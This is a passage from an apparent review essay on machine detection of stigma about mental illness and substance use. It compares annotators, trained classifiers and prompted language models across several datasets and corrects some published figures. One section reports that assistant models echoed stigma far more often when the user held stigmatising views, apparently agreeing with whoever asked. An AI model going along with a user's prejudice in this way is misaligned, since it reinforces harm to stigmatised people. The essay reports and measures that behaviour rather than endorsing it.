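Studies also disagree about whether pity is linked to helping. Dabas reviews one from 1998 in which people who felt more pity were more willing to help, and one from 2002 in which only anger was related to helping. In Dabas's own survey, the description of schizophrenia received the highest ratings for both pity and avoidance, and respondents expected less help for that person than for someone with depression or social anxiety. This is a good reason not to assume that pity is benign, though it doesn't prove that pity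 causes avoidance.

The sensible test is whether the writer treats the person as less capable or less entitled to decide. An annotator can apply that test to a sentence, but not to the word "pity" or "help" on its own. The objection therefore supports defining the categories carefully much more strongly than it supports dropping them.

### Who needs which reply?

Finer labels could help a moderator most with posts that contain stigma but deserve no punishment. Baes and colleagues describe a hopeful Reddit post by someone in recovery who admits to shame and guilt about alcoholism. A yes-or-no stigma classifier would correctly flag it, but a website that hid every flagged post would hide this one along with the insults. With a self-stigma label, the moderator could see that the writer may need encouragement.

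The mode label could protect many patients' accounts of rejection in the same way. It would help less with journalists and campaigners, whose descriptions of discrimination can have the same mode as the discrimination itself. The roles in SDARE-Bench handle this better, because someone who repeats a prejudice to argue against it can be labelled a defender.

Roles also matter for AI assistants. Fong and colleagues had eight language models reply to their single messages, then used a classifier trained on human judgements to find replies that expressed or accepted stigma.

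| Role of the user | Replies with stigma |
|---|---|
| Stigmatiser | 69.0% |
| Reinforcer | 63.5% |
| Target who stigmatises himself or herself | 25.0% |
| Target | 12.8% |

The models apparently tended to agree with whoever was asking. A developer who saw only an average over all users could easily miss this. Fong and colleagues do not prescribe a good reply, and the labels don't determine one, but the labels show which users most need a reply that disagrees with them.

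### Blame and fear in different diagnoses

Finer labels would also let researchers track particular sentiments about particular diagnoses. This is worth doing because, in questionnaires, people expect different kinds of stigma for different diagnoses. Dabas randomly assigned 303 Canadian psychology students to read about a person with social anxiety disorder, depression or schizophrenia, and asked how the public would react. The students expected the most blame for depression, the most avoidance for schizophrenia and the least avoidance for social anxiety.

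The students were mostly young women, and were rating other people's attitudes instead of their own. But earlier reviews that Dabas summarises fit the same pattern. People regard schizophrenia and alcoholism as more dangerous and unpredictable than depression, and see depression as dangerous mainly to the person who has it. They also want more distance from people with addictions or schizophrenia than from people with depression.

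A campaign against "mental health stigma" in general could therefore succeed with one diagnosis and fail with another. Baes and colleagues cite a study of British newspapers from 1992 to 2008 in which coverage of depression improved, while schizophrenia continued to appear mostly in bad news. A stigma score averaged over both conditions could have fallen while attitudes to schizophrenia stayed the same.

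Nobody can yet make this comparison with the two labelled collections on mental illness. The interviews cover only depression, and the news and Reddit passages contain too little stigma about depression and too few examples of blame and fear. A fair comparison would need a large random sample for each diagnosis, all labelled with the same categories.

In research on substance use, Roesler and colleagues used their classifiers to label the kinds of stigma in about 161,000 more Reddit posts. Internalized stigma was the most common kind in posts about alcohol and cannabis, but anticipated stigma was the most common in posts about opioids. Some of this difference could be due to classifier errors.

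Wang and colleagues then grouped 8,627 users who wrote stigma-related posts by the kind of stigma, the substance, the setting and the people involved, and found seven patterns. In one group, 1,217 users mainly anticipated stigma; 58% of them mentioned opioids and 53% mentioned healthcare. They might benefit more from visibly nonjudgmental clinics than from help with shame, which would suit users whose posts showed only internalized stigma. Wang and colleagues suggest tailoring support to such patterns, but did not test whether tailored support works better.

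## Is a yes-or-no classifier enough if it is trained on stigma itself?

Toxicity classifiers face two objections, that they measure the wrong thing and that they give only a yes-or-no result. A binary classifier trained on stigma addresses only the first, so its results help to show which objection matters more. If it works well, the main fault of the older tools was that they measured toxicity. If it works badly, the cause may be the yes-or-no format, too few training examples, or an unclear definition of where stigma begins. So far, the best such classifiers have been right about nine times in ten on text that resembles their training data, and much less often on other text.

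### Service users choose a classifier

For *Identifying schizophrenia stigma on Twitter* (2022), Jilka, Odoi and colleagues collected tweets from early 2018 containing words such as "schizophrenia", "psychotic" or "schizo". Two researchers who had themselves used mental health services ("service users") labelled 746 of these tweets and judged 299 (40%) stigmatizing.

A group of young service users who advised on how to measure success considered misses worse than false alarms, so Jilka and colleagues looked for the model with the fewest misses. They trained eight models on 80% of the tweets and tested them on the remaining 150 or so, about 60 of which were stigmatizing. The two best were a linear support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, and a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees.

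| Model | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 3 | 10 | 91% | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 11 | 11 | 87% | 0.94 |

The researchers chose the support vector machine as the best model, although the random forest had a higher AUC. The support vector machine found about 95% of the stigmatizing tweets, but this figure is probably too high, because they used the same small test set to choose the model and to score it.

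The winning model missed far more stigma on new tweets. Another service user, who could see the model's labels, checked 797 tweets and labeled 51% as stigmatizing, compared with the model's 42%. The model missed 102 of the stigmatizing tweets, about a quarter. Two more raters checked 482 tweets blind, and by their labels the model missed 96 and 99. Some of the increase in misses may be due to the new raters, who could have used a different threshold for stigma than the two people whose labels the model was trained on.

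Jilka and colleagues compare their classifier's 91% accuracy with 64% for an earlier one trained on labels from a clinician and a student, and attribute the difference to the involvement of service users. But the earlier classifier also had to recognise seven other themes, which is harder, so the comparison doesn't show whose labels were better.

### An F1 of 0.89 on a balanced sample

*A Comparison of the Psycholinguistic Styles of Schizophrenia-Related Stigma and Depression-Related Stigma* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2020) used far more data. Coders read 19,224 posts about schizophrenia on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and judged 26% of them stigmatizing. The researchers deleted the word "schizophrenia" from the posts so that it could not affect the word counts, then used software to count how often each post used words from categories such as anger, death and social life.

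The best of four algorithms had an F1 of 0.89, with precision and recall also at 0.89. The other three scored between 0.57 and 0.70, and Li and colleagues could not explain why the algorithms differed so much.

The test set also contained equal numbers of stigmatizing and harmless posts, which makes high precision easier to reach. If the classifier made errors at the same rates on all the original posts, it would find about 4,490 of the 5,041 stigmatizing ones and wrongly flag about 1,560 of the 14,183 harmless ones. Its precision would then be about 0.74, and it would fall to about 0.59 in a collection where 15% of texts are stigmatizing.

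Stigmatizing posts used more words about death and anger, such as "kill" and "hate". Counting these words may work well for finding posts that call people with schizophrenia dangerous, which made up 27% of the stigmatizing posts. It would not help find a post in which someone politely says they would prefer a different office-mate.

The single label also doesn't show what the coders counted as stigma. They included 281 posts that glorified people with schizophrenia, for example by calling them charming. A researcher measuring rejection would have to remove these posts, but a yes-or-no classifier gives no way to do so.

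### From interviews to news and Reddit

Baes and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained to detect stigma in one kind of text could detect it in another. They took Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, and trained it further on the chatbot interviews about Avery that Meng and colleagues collected. They merged the seven stigma labels into one, so the model only classified each text as stigma or not.

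On interview answers that it had not seen, the model was right 91.7% of the time. On the news and Reddit passages, it was right 30.6% of the time. The published precision and recall imply these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Stigmatizing passages (87) | 59 | 28 |
| Harmless passages (383) | 298 | 85 |

The model flagged 68% of the stigmatizing passages and 78% of the harmless ones. The gap could be partly due to chance, but a moderator would have done at least as well by picking passages at random.

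Baes and colleagues suggest that the model had learned superficial cues, such as evaluative talk about mental illness. This is plausible because the chatbot asked every participant for an opinion of Avery, so doing well on the interviews mostly requires telling unfavourable answers from favourable ones. News reports and Reddit posts about mental illness often describe symptoms, crimes and family rows in unfavourable language, but most of it isn't a judgement on people with the illness. A classifier that treated all of it as stigma would flag most passages, as this one did.

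Other differences between the two collections may have contributed. The interviews cover only depression and only participants' views of someone else, whereas 38 of the 87 stigmatizing passages in the other collection include stigma from the perspective of the person who suffers it. Stigma is also more common in the interviews (46% versus 19%). This higher rate could explain why the model flagged too much, but not why it flagged harmless passages at least as often as stigmatizing ones.

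Baes and colleagues then continued the training on their own passages, testing only on passages they had held back. Accuracy rose to 75.5%, but a model trained on their passages alone reached 75.3%, so the interviews had not measurably helped. Both models found less than a third of the stigma. Each had only about 70 stigmatizing passages to learn from, so this result is weak evidence of how well a binary classifier could do with several thousand.

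### Four language models and a plain question

In May 2026, Baes and colleagues put the yes-or-no question to four general-purpose language models, without training them on the task. With the plainest prompt, which gave no definition or examples, the models' precision and recall correspond to these counts:

| Model | Stigma found (of 87) | False alarms (of 383) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
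| GPT-5.5 | 75 | 192 | 56.6% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 102 | 73.4% | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57 | 127 | 66.6% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 82 | 70.4% | 0.30 |

GPT-5.5 had a recall of 0.862, so it found 75 of the 87 stigmatizing passages. Its precision was 0.281, so it flagged about 267 passages in total. About 192 of those were false alarms, which is half of all the harmless passages.

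Baes and colleagues tried four models with five prompts, and no combination was as accurate as a program that always answers "no" (78.1% at best, against 81.5%). But that program would miss every stigmatizing passage, while GPT-5.5, which had the lowest accuracy in the table, found the most. A moderator who read only the passages GPT-5.5 flagged would read 267 instead of 470 and miss 12 of the 87 stigmatizing ones.

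The models would probably do better on ordinary text. The last batch consists of passages on which GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed, so at least one of them had to be wrong each time. GPT-5.5 may also share some mistakes with GPT-5.2 Pro, which helped to select other passages. The ranking of the models is uncertain too, partly because Sonnet ran without extended reasoning while the other three reasoned before answering. These figures don't show how well models released since May would do.

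### How much does the right question help?

Gemini correctly flagged 64 stigmatizing passages and wrongly flagged 102 harmless ones. On the same passages, a toxicity threshold low enough to catch 64 stigmatizing ones would also flag about 233 harmless ones, if the scores follow bell curves as in the earlier estimates. Both methods give a yes or a no, but by this rough estimate, asking about stigma produces less than half as many false alarms.

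| Model | False alarms | Toxicity score's false alarms for the same amount of stigma found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 192 | about 294 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 102 | about 233 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 127 | about 198 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82 | about 86 |

This suggests that measuring toxicity rather than stigma was a large part of the problem, and that a binary classifier can improve a lot without finer labels. But the four language models are much larger and more capable than the toxicity classifier, and DeepSeek did hardly better than the toxicity scores even though its prompt asked about stigma. Baes and colleagues did not ask the same language model separately whether each passage was toxic and whether it was stigmatizing, which would have been a cleaner test.

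### What the decision rules changed

When Baes and colleagues gave Sonnet only a definition of stigma, it had 102 false alarms and 40 misses. Adding ten examples to the prompt reduced the false alarms to 86. With the decision rules added as well, Sonnet had 47 false alarms and 56 misses. The next table shows the effect of adding the rules to prompts that already had the definition and the examples.

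| Model | False alarms, without and with rules | Misses, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86 → 47 | 40 → 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 127 → 87 | 25 → 39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 131 → 94 | 38 → 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 140 → 135 | 18 → 22 |

The rules made Sonnet only slightly better at telling stigma from harmless text. It raised 55 fewer flags, with 39 fewer false alarms and 16 fewer correct flags. Discarding 55 of its flags at random would have removed about 36 false alarms and 19 correct flags. Baes and colleagues conclude that the rules improved performance. Accuracy and false alarms did improve, but F1, which balances precision and recall, fell for every model except DeepSeek.

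Sonnet's false alarms on passages about schizophrenia fell from 32 to 11, which accounted for more than half of the total reduction. But Sonnet then found only 10 of the 22 stigmatizing passages about schizophrenia, down from 16.

A better prompt might have achieved more. The longest prompt contradicted itself, because its definition of stigma, from Link and Phelan, requires every element from labelling to discrimination to occur together, while its rules require only one sign. Hardly any single passage contains all the elements. The prompt also left out the annotators' exception for negative remarks about one particular situation. All ten examples contained stigma, so the models had no harmless passage to compare them with.

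With the rules, Sonnet flagged 78 passages, close to the true total of 87, giving an estimated rate of stigma of 17% instead of 19%. But 47 of the 78 flags were wrong, and the total was close only because the misses roughly balanced these false alarms. If next year's news contained more grim but harmless stories about mental illness, measured stigma could rise while actual stigma stayed the same.

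### Typical errors

Many false alarms were on passages that describe illness or trouble without blaming anyone. One was a news report about disruptive pupils during a "national mental health crisis", which explained their outbursts as a way to get their needs met. Another was a Reddit post whose author wrote that people with borderline personality disorder lash out when they feel cornered, and that those who care most about them tend to get hurt the most. Baes and colleagues call this post a difficult case, and some readers would agree with the models, since it makes a general claim about how people with the diagnosis treat others.

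The missed posts often had a mild tone or contained only a few stigmatizing words in a long text. In one post, a teenager complains at length about strict parents and their rules on grades, chores and screen time. Near the end, the teenager mentions a stepfather who dismisses the ADHD diagnosis and a mother who calls it an excuse. In another, two autistic adults who rely on daily support worry that the government will overlook disabled people again. The annotators counted this as structural stigma, though it could also be read as criticism of stigma, which their rules exclude.

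Baes and colleagues graded the difficulty of each passage by how much the annotators had disagreed about it and how confident they had been. Averaged over all models and prompts, the error rate was 24% for easy passages, 36% for moderate ones and 51% for hard ones. Baes and colleagues conclude that the errors were concentrated in the cases that people also found difficult. But most of the errors can't be put down to borderline cases, because only 48 of the 470 passages were hard. On average, each model and prompt made about 148 errors, and only about 25 of those were on hard passages.

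### The same question in Chinese

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B on interview answers from the corpus of Meng and colleagues, in English and in Chinese translation, with instructions in the matching language. They ran each item 30 times per model in each language and took the majority verdict.

| Model | Recall in English | Recall in Chinese | Precision in English | Precision in Chinese |
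|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.466 | 0.428 | 0.943 | 0.927 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.547 | 0.441 | 0.930 | 0.927 |

Both models missed more stigma in Chinese, while precision hardly changed. The increase in missed stigma is small and only just significant for GPT-4o (p = .041), but it is clear for Qwen3. A website that used Qwen3 in both languages would miss about 10 more of every 100 stigmatizing answers in Chinese.

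Xu and Hu suggest that the models absorbed social attitudes from their training text in each language. They report that both models also chose more stigmatizing answers in Chinese than in English on most attitude questionnaires. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that the attitudes caused the misses. Translation may have softened some answers, although a second translation method gave broadly similar results. The instructions and answers changed language together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The conversations were also translated from English, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models detect stigma that Chinese speakers express in their own words.

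Even in English, these models missed about half of the stigma in the interview answers, though more than nine in ten of their flags were right. GPT-5.5 made the opposite error on the news and Reddit passages, raising false alarms. The difference may be partly because these models are older. The interview answers are also mostly polite, while many of the harmless news and Reddit passages are grim, so a model that relied on tone would miss stigma in the interviews and raise false alarms in the passages.

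### Keywords and anti-autistic language

*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reliance on surface features in four small open models from the Gemma, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families. The researchers gave the models about 2,100 Reddit sentences with the surrounding text and asked whether each sentence was ableist towards autistic people. The task is close to detecting stigma about mental illness, although autism is a developmental condition.

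The models often flagged "aspie", an outdated and disputed word for an autistic person, even when writers used it about themselves. They nearly always flagged slurs, including those quoted by writers who were objecting to them. But they tended not to flag sentences that the human annotators had labelled ableist for describing autism as a deficit or an illness. Giving the models 58 labelled examples of such sentences didn't correct this.

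Training a model on labels for stigma itself didn't solve the problem either. *AUTALIC* (2024) reports that BERT, an older language model, still had a high false-positive rate after further training on the paper's dataset of labeled sentences. The paper warns that using such a classifier for moderation could lead to unfair censorship.

These results don't carry over completely to mental illness. The annotators objected to medical language about autism, but under the rules Baes and colleagues used, a doctor who calls schizophrenia an illness isn't expressing stigma. The four models are also much smaller than those Baes and colleagues tested.

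Rizvi and colleagues also argue that a yes-or-no label is adequate for this task. They first gave the models a third option, for sentences that were unrelated to autism or needed more context. The models used it almost interchangeably with "not ableist", and DeepSeek sometimes returned values that weren't among the options, such as 0.5 and 8. With only two options, DeepSeek and Gemma became more consistent. This is a good reason to leave out an "unsure" label when using small models, but it isn't evidence against separate labels for fear, blame or pity, because the third option did not describe a kind of ableism.

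## How well can models tell one kind of stigma from another?

Models can identify the kind of stigma fairly well in the chatbot interviews about Avery, where each question is about one kind. They do much worse on news and Reddit passages and on text written by language models.

### Eight labels for the interview answers

Meng and colleagues tested models on 829 interview answers. Each model had to choose one of the seven stigma labels or "non-stigmatizing". The plainest prompt listed the eight labels without defining them. A longer prompt added one example for each label, and the longest also included the annotators' codebook. The table gives macro-F1, which counts every label equally.

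| Model | Labels only | With examples | With examples and codebook | Trained on the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.456 | 0.576 | 0.757 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.449 | 0.545 | 0.752 | – |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.238 | 0.478 | 0.662 | – |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.318 | 0.429 | 0.584 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.307 | 0.383 | 0.521 | – |
| RoBERTa | – | – | – | 0.755 |

The published table gives RoBERTa's macro-F1 as 0.885, but the scores for each label show that the figures are in the wrong columns. RoBERTa's macro-F1 is 0.755, and 0.885 is its accuracy. A macro-F1 of 0.885 is impossible because RoBERTa found none of the eight "pity" answers in the test. Its F1 for that label is therefore 0, and an average over eight labels that includes a 0 can't exceed 0.875.

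With these corrections, RoBERTa and GPT-4o have almost the same macro-F1, although RoBERTa made 95 errors and GPT-4o made 137. The scores are close because of the rare pity label. Without it, the average F1 would be about 0.86 for RoBERTa and 0.81 for GPT-4o. So RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained on about 2,500 labelled answers, did better overall than GPT-4o, which had only written instructions.

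### What the examples and the codebook changed

GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose at each step, but its accuracy fell slightly when it received the examples, from 57.8% to 56.1%. The published scores imply approximately these counts:

| Prompt | Right | Harmless answers labelled as stigma | Stigma labelled as harmless | Wrong kind of stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 479 | 133 | 119 | 98 |
| With examples | 465 | 279 | 23 | 62 |
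| With examples and codebook | 692 | 67 | 40 | 30 |

With the examples, GPT-4o missed much less stigma but flagged 279 of the 441 harmless answers. Macro-F1 still rose because better results on the seven stigma labels outweighed worse results on the one label for harmless answers.

The examples may have caused the false alarms, because some of them sound sympathetic. In the example of coercive segregation, a participant would not recommend hospital unless Avery were a danger to someone, and would start with talking therapy. The example of fear begins with "No" and warns against treating people like Avery differently. Labelling such answers as stigma without explanation could lead a model to label almost any answer that way. When given only the labels, GPT-4o applied the coercive segregation label 23 times, 22 of them correctly. With the examples, it applied the label about 123 times, 56 of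 them correctly.

The codebook probably helps partly because the label names are misleading. "Stigmatizing (helping)" means withholding help, which a model can't easily guess. With only the labels, GPT-4o used this label 96 times and was right 12 times. With the codebook, it used the label 50 times and was right 31 times, missing only one of the 32 answers that fit it.

The codebook also settles cases that a sensible reader could decide either way. An answer that mixes stigmatizing and non-stigmatizing statements counts as stigmatizing. Offering help only on certain conditions counts as withholding it, and being extra cautious around someone counts as fear. Part of the improvement therefore comes from learning the annotators' conventions rather than from recognizing stigma better. Meng and colleagues did not test the definitions, keywords and rules separately, so we can't tell which helped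 most.

Even with the codebook, GPT-4o overused the coercive segregation label. Of the 97 answers it labeled this way, 38 should have had a different label. One rule in the codebook may have contributed, because it counts the suggestion that someone needs treatment, "with or without obtaining consent", as coercive segregation. A model could apply this rule to ordinary advice to see a therapist. But Llama-3.3-70B had the same rule, and about 86% of its coercive segregation labels were correct.

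### The 137 remaining errors

Meng and colleagues read all 137 answers that GPT-4o got wrong with the codebook. They describe several patterns of stigma that the model struggled to recognise, without counting how often each occurred:

- **Views attributed to others.** One participant said that neighbours "may find it hard to understand Avery's outbursts", which may have been a way to avoid expressing a personal opinion.
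- **Misused psychiatric terms.** Some participants called people with mental illness "paranoid" without any medical basis.
- **Coercive advice.** One participant said that Avery "definitely needs to talk to someone", which leaves Avery little say in the matter.
- **Special treatment.** One participant would choose words more carefully because of Avery's "delicate position".
- **Patronizing remarks.** One participant thought that people like Avery "need to be taught how to deal with everyday life".
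- **Trivializing remarks.** One participant felt that Avery's problems "can be overcome if they want".

These patterns can explain only about half of the errors. In 67 of the 137, GPT-4o labelled a harmless answer as stigma, so there was no hidden stigma to detect.

Some of the examples are also weak. To illustrate misused terms, Meng and colleagues quote a participant who would "become paranoid" about making Avery angry, but the participant was describing themselves. The person who wanted Avery to be taught was arguing against sending Avery to hospital. The one who said Avery needed to talk to someone added that there was "no weakness there". GPT-4o also had no option to label a remark as patronizing.

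### Why interview answers are easier to label

Each interview question covers one kind of stigma, and the models received the question along with the answer. If the chatbot asks whether someone would accept Avery as a tenant, a stigmatizing answer will usually be about social distance. The model then only has to classify the answer as stigmatizing or not. The codebook makes this shortcut easier by organising its rules by topic, with instructions for "when discussing" responsibility, anger and so on.

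RoBERTa's errors fit this explanation. In about 74 of its 95 errors, RoBERTa misjudged whether an answer contained stigma, and in only about 21 did it confuse one kind of stigma with another. Running the test again without the chatbot's questions would show how much the models depend on them, although some answers would then be too vague for anyone to label.

A Reddit post or news article has no such question, so the model has to work out from the text alone which labels apply.

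### Who expresses the stigma, and where it comes from

Baes and colleagues gave four language models the 87 news and Reddit passages that annotators had marked as stigmatizing, and asked the models only to classify the stigma, not to detect it. For stigma mode, the models had to decide whether a passage expressed or enacted stigma, reported it from the perspective of the person who suffers it, or did both.

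| Model | Accuracy on mode with definitions and examples | With decision rules added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.7% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.8% | 57.5% |

A program that always answered "expressed or enacted" would be right 56.3% of the time, and without the rules only GPT-5.5 did much better. The rules helped every model except DeepSeek.

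Some of this improvement, too, may come from learning a convention, because a model can't infer from the text that self-stigma always counts as both modes. Since 23 of the 87 passages have both modes, a model that has learned the convention can improve a lot.

In practice, a model would have to find the stigmatizing passages before it could identify their mode. Given the rules for detecting stigma, GPT-5.5 flagged 200 of the 470 passages, and 65 of these were stigmatizing. If it then identified the mode of those 65 with its usual accuracy, about 53 of the 200 flagged passages would be stigmatizing and labeled with the right mode.

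GPT-5.5 was the most accurate at identifying the domain of stigma (public, self, structural or associative), reaching 75.9% when given examples. The other three models never exceeded 63.2%. At least 56 of the 87 passages have "public" as their only domain, so always answering "public" would be correct at least 64% of the time, more often than any of those three models. The three models rarely missed a correct domain, but they often added a wrong one. With the plainest prompt, for instance, Sonnet's recall averaged 0.99 across the four domains, while its precision averaged 0.57.

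But a program that always answers "public" would be useless to a moderator looking for self-stigma, and all four models easily beat it on macro-F1. The models can tell the domains apart to some extent, but most aren't yet reliable enough for someone to use their labels without checking them.

### Beliefs that are hard to separate

Baes and colleagues also asked the models whether public stigma consisted of beliefs, emotions or behaviour. Gemini scored highest, at 73.7%, when given examples. Always answering "beliefs" would have been right for at least three-quarters of the 57 passages in this test.

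The models did worst at naming the particular belief. This test used 49 passages and 11 possible beliefs, and a passage could have several. No model got the full set right for more than 12 passages (24%), and with some prompts DeepSeek did so for only five.

This measure is strict, because a model that finds two correct beliefs but adds an incorrect third gets no credit. GPT-5.5 was often partly right. When Baes and colleagues scored each belief separately, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.56 with definitions in the prompt.

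Many of the errors involved beliefs that are close in meaning:

- personal responsibility and trivialization
- control over the illness and personal responsibility
- support for segregation and incompetence
- dangerousness and lack of control

In the invented sentence "He'd be back at work by now if he stopped making excuses," the speaker thinks the man could control his illness, holds him responsible for it, and doubts that it is serious, so an annotator could defend any of these three labels. "You never know what he'll do next" could mean that a man is dangerous or only that he is unpredictable. Meng and colleagues put both ideas under fear, so a model using their labels can't confuse the two.

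These errors are less harmful than confusing blame with pity would be. A moderator replying to the first sentence could say much the same thing whether the label was "personal responsibility" or "control over the illness". Merging such labels would probably raise the scores but lose some detail.

More detailed prompts gave mixed results. Baes and colleagues conclude that definitions helped models distinguish beliefs, but compared with the plainest prompt, definitions alone clearly raised macro-F1 only for GPT-5.5, from 0.50 to 0.56. Gemini's score fell from 0.48 to 0.42. Increasing the number of examples from one to ten also consistently improved only GPT-5.5's performance.

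### Labels with one to five examples

Many of the labels are too rare to test meaningfully. Ten of the public stigma labels have only one to five passages each. Blame and fear have two each, and social distancing has one.

If a model correctly labels both passages about blame, its measured recall is 100%, and a single error would lower it to 50%. A model that finds only 16% of blame in general would still label both correctly about one time in forty. Two of the four confusions listed above involve blame, so they may reflect one or two unusual passages.

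The published confidence intervals (ranges of plausible values) show the same problem. On the five passages with a behaviour label, several models reached a macro-F1 of 0.93, with an interval from 0.29 to 1.00. GPT-5.5's best macro-F1 for domain was 0.88, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.93. Baes and colleagues calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling the same passages at random. The only passage with associative stigma is missing from about a third of such samples, which probably explains why the interval extends so low.

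This collection can show that models have trouble with fine distinctions across the beliefs as a whole, but not whether they detect fear better than blame or would detect a polite wish for social distance.

### Generated messages and group chats

SDARE-Bench has many more examples of each label because Fong and colleagues had language models write examples to fit the labels. The researchers asked eight other models to decide whether each item contained stigma and, if so, to identify its source, its components and the speakers' roles. The table shows the average accuracy.

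| What the models had to identify | Single messages | Group chats |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of stigma | 69% | 74% |
| Source | 51% | 49% |
| Stereotype | 53% | 41% |
| Prejudice | 48% | 34% |
| Discrimination | 52% | 43% |
| Role | 55% | 59% |

The models detected stigma slightly more often in group chats but were worse at telling whether it was stereotype, prejudice or discrimination. A chat has four speakers and eight turns, so it contains more signs of stigma but also more remarks that could suggest a different label.

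DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best model at detecting stigma, with 89% accuracy on single messages and 98% on group chats. But its accuracy at identifying the form of prejudice was only 52% on single messages and 42% on group chats.

The averages for the components are hard to interpret because they include stigma-free items, for which the right answer is "none". A model that missed all stigma would still get those items right. Fong and colleagues also report a combined score that counts the finer labels only where a model correctly detected stigma. That score implies that, in those cases, the models got each finer label right about 49% of the time in single messages and 47% in group chats. Guessing at random among five stereotypes and "none" would be right about 17% of the time, so the models did use some information in the text.

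The reference labels may also be wrong for some items. Fong and colleagues assigned the labels before the language models wrote the text. Two psychologists rated 100 items, and another language model checked the rest. An item with stigma could stay in the collection if its text matched the intended stigma to some degree. If a message meant to express discomfort sounded more like fear, a tested model that answered "fear" would be marked wrong even though its reading was reasonable.

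Unfamiliar terms don't seem to be the main cause of the low scores. When Fong and colleagues added definitions, most results changed only modestly. Accuracy on the speaker's role rose by 6 percentage points for single messages but fell by 10 for group chats.

Several of the eight models are small or old, such as Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. None comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the strongest current models would probably score higher. These averages also combine mental illness with the other stigmas in the benchmark.

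### Shame is easier to detect than rejection

Roesler and colleagues built three classifiers for stigma about drugs and alcohol, one each for internalized, anticipated and enacted stigma. Each classifier combined RoBERTa with lists of words linked to that kind of stigma, such as words about shame or secrecy. For all three kinds, the best combined model was significantly better than RoBERTa alone. The largest gain was about 7 points of macro-F1 (on a scale of 100), for anticipated stigma.

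The classifiers were best at detecting internalized stigma, which had the most examples and which people often express directly, with words such as "ashamed". Anticipated and enacted stigma involve other people and many kinds of action, from a disapproving look to an eviction. Words such as "junkie" are also poor evidence of enacted stigma, since people in recovery sometimes use them about themselves.

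The errors often involved time or motive. The classifier for enacted stigma flagged a post whose author only expected to be disowned by relatives. RoBERTa alone made fewer such errors, so the word lists that improved the overall results probably made these errors more common. The classifiers also flagged posts in which drinkers mocked someone for giving up alcohol, which the annotators did not count as stigma about substance use.

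### Better detection or only better description?

Finer labels have clearly improved descriptions of stigma, but so far there is little evidence that they help models find more of it. In a rough comparison on the same interviews, RoBERTa, trained on eight labels, was about 91% accurate when judged only on whether it recognised stigma, and the larger model that Baes and colleagues trained with a single stigma label reached 91.7%. Training on eight labels apparently didn't harm detection, but it didn't improve it either. RoBERTa is much smaller, though, so the finer labels might have helped it nearly match the larger model's accuracy.

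For prompted models, written guidance seems to matter more than the number of labels. When Xu and Hu tested GPT-4o on answers from the same interviews, it found 47% of the stigma in English, and 94% of its flags were right. GPT-4o found about 69% when given the names of the eight labels, but only 67% of its flags were right. When it was also given the codebook, it found about 90%, and 84% of its flags were right. The samples and prompts differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Adding much of the codebook to a plain yes-or-no question might work just as well.

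A fair test would train the same model twice on the same texts, once with the finer labels and once with those labels merged into "stigma", and compare how much stigma each version finds in new text. None of these four studies ran this test.

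## Do people agree on what is stigmatizing?

A model's answer counts as right when it matches a human label, so the scores reported so far depend on how consistently people assign those labels. Trained annotators agreed fairly well on the interview answers about Avery and much less on the news and Reddit passages. In both collections, they disagreed mainly about whether a text contained stigma at all.

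### Agreement beyond luck

Two annotators who each call 90% of texts harmless will agree on at least 80% of them, even if they never flag the same text. Researchers therefore correct for chance, most often with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each flagged texts at random, at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

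When almost all texts are harmless, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) calls this the "Kappa paradox". Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no question, the estimate is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of texts that the annotators flag. This estimate shrinks as one answer becomes rare, so AC1 stays closer to the raw percentage of agreement. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of .565 and an AC1 of .757.

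Many papers describe a kappa of .61 to .80 as "substantial", following Landis and Koch's scale. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the scale was arbitrary. Geijer and colleagues warn against applying the scale to AC1 or comparing AC1 values with kappa values.

### Two assistants and a codebook

Meng and colleagues had their two research assistants practise on interview answers and revise the codebook until kappa reached .6. The assistants then labelled the interviews in batches and met after each batch to settle their disagreements. Kappa was .55 and .53 for the first two batches, which had ten participants each. It was between .66 and .79 for the next four batches and .66 for the last, which had more than 200 participants. Agreement improved early and then levelled off. Overall kappa was .71.

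The assistants also gave identical labels to 87.4% of the answers. Given how common each label is in the final collection, that should give a kappa of about .81, not the reported .71. The researchers may have calculated the two figures on different sets of answers, for instance before and after removing the uninformative ones.

If a model matches the final labels much more often than the two assistants matched each other, its high score is hard to interpret. The model might be better at recognizing stigma, or it might only have learned more of the assistants' labeling habits.

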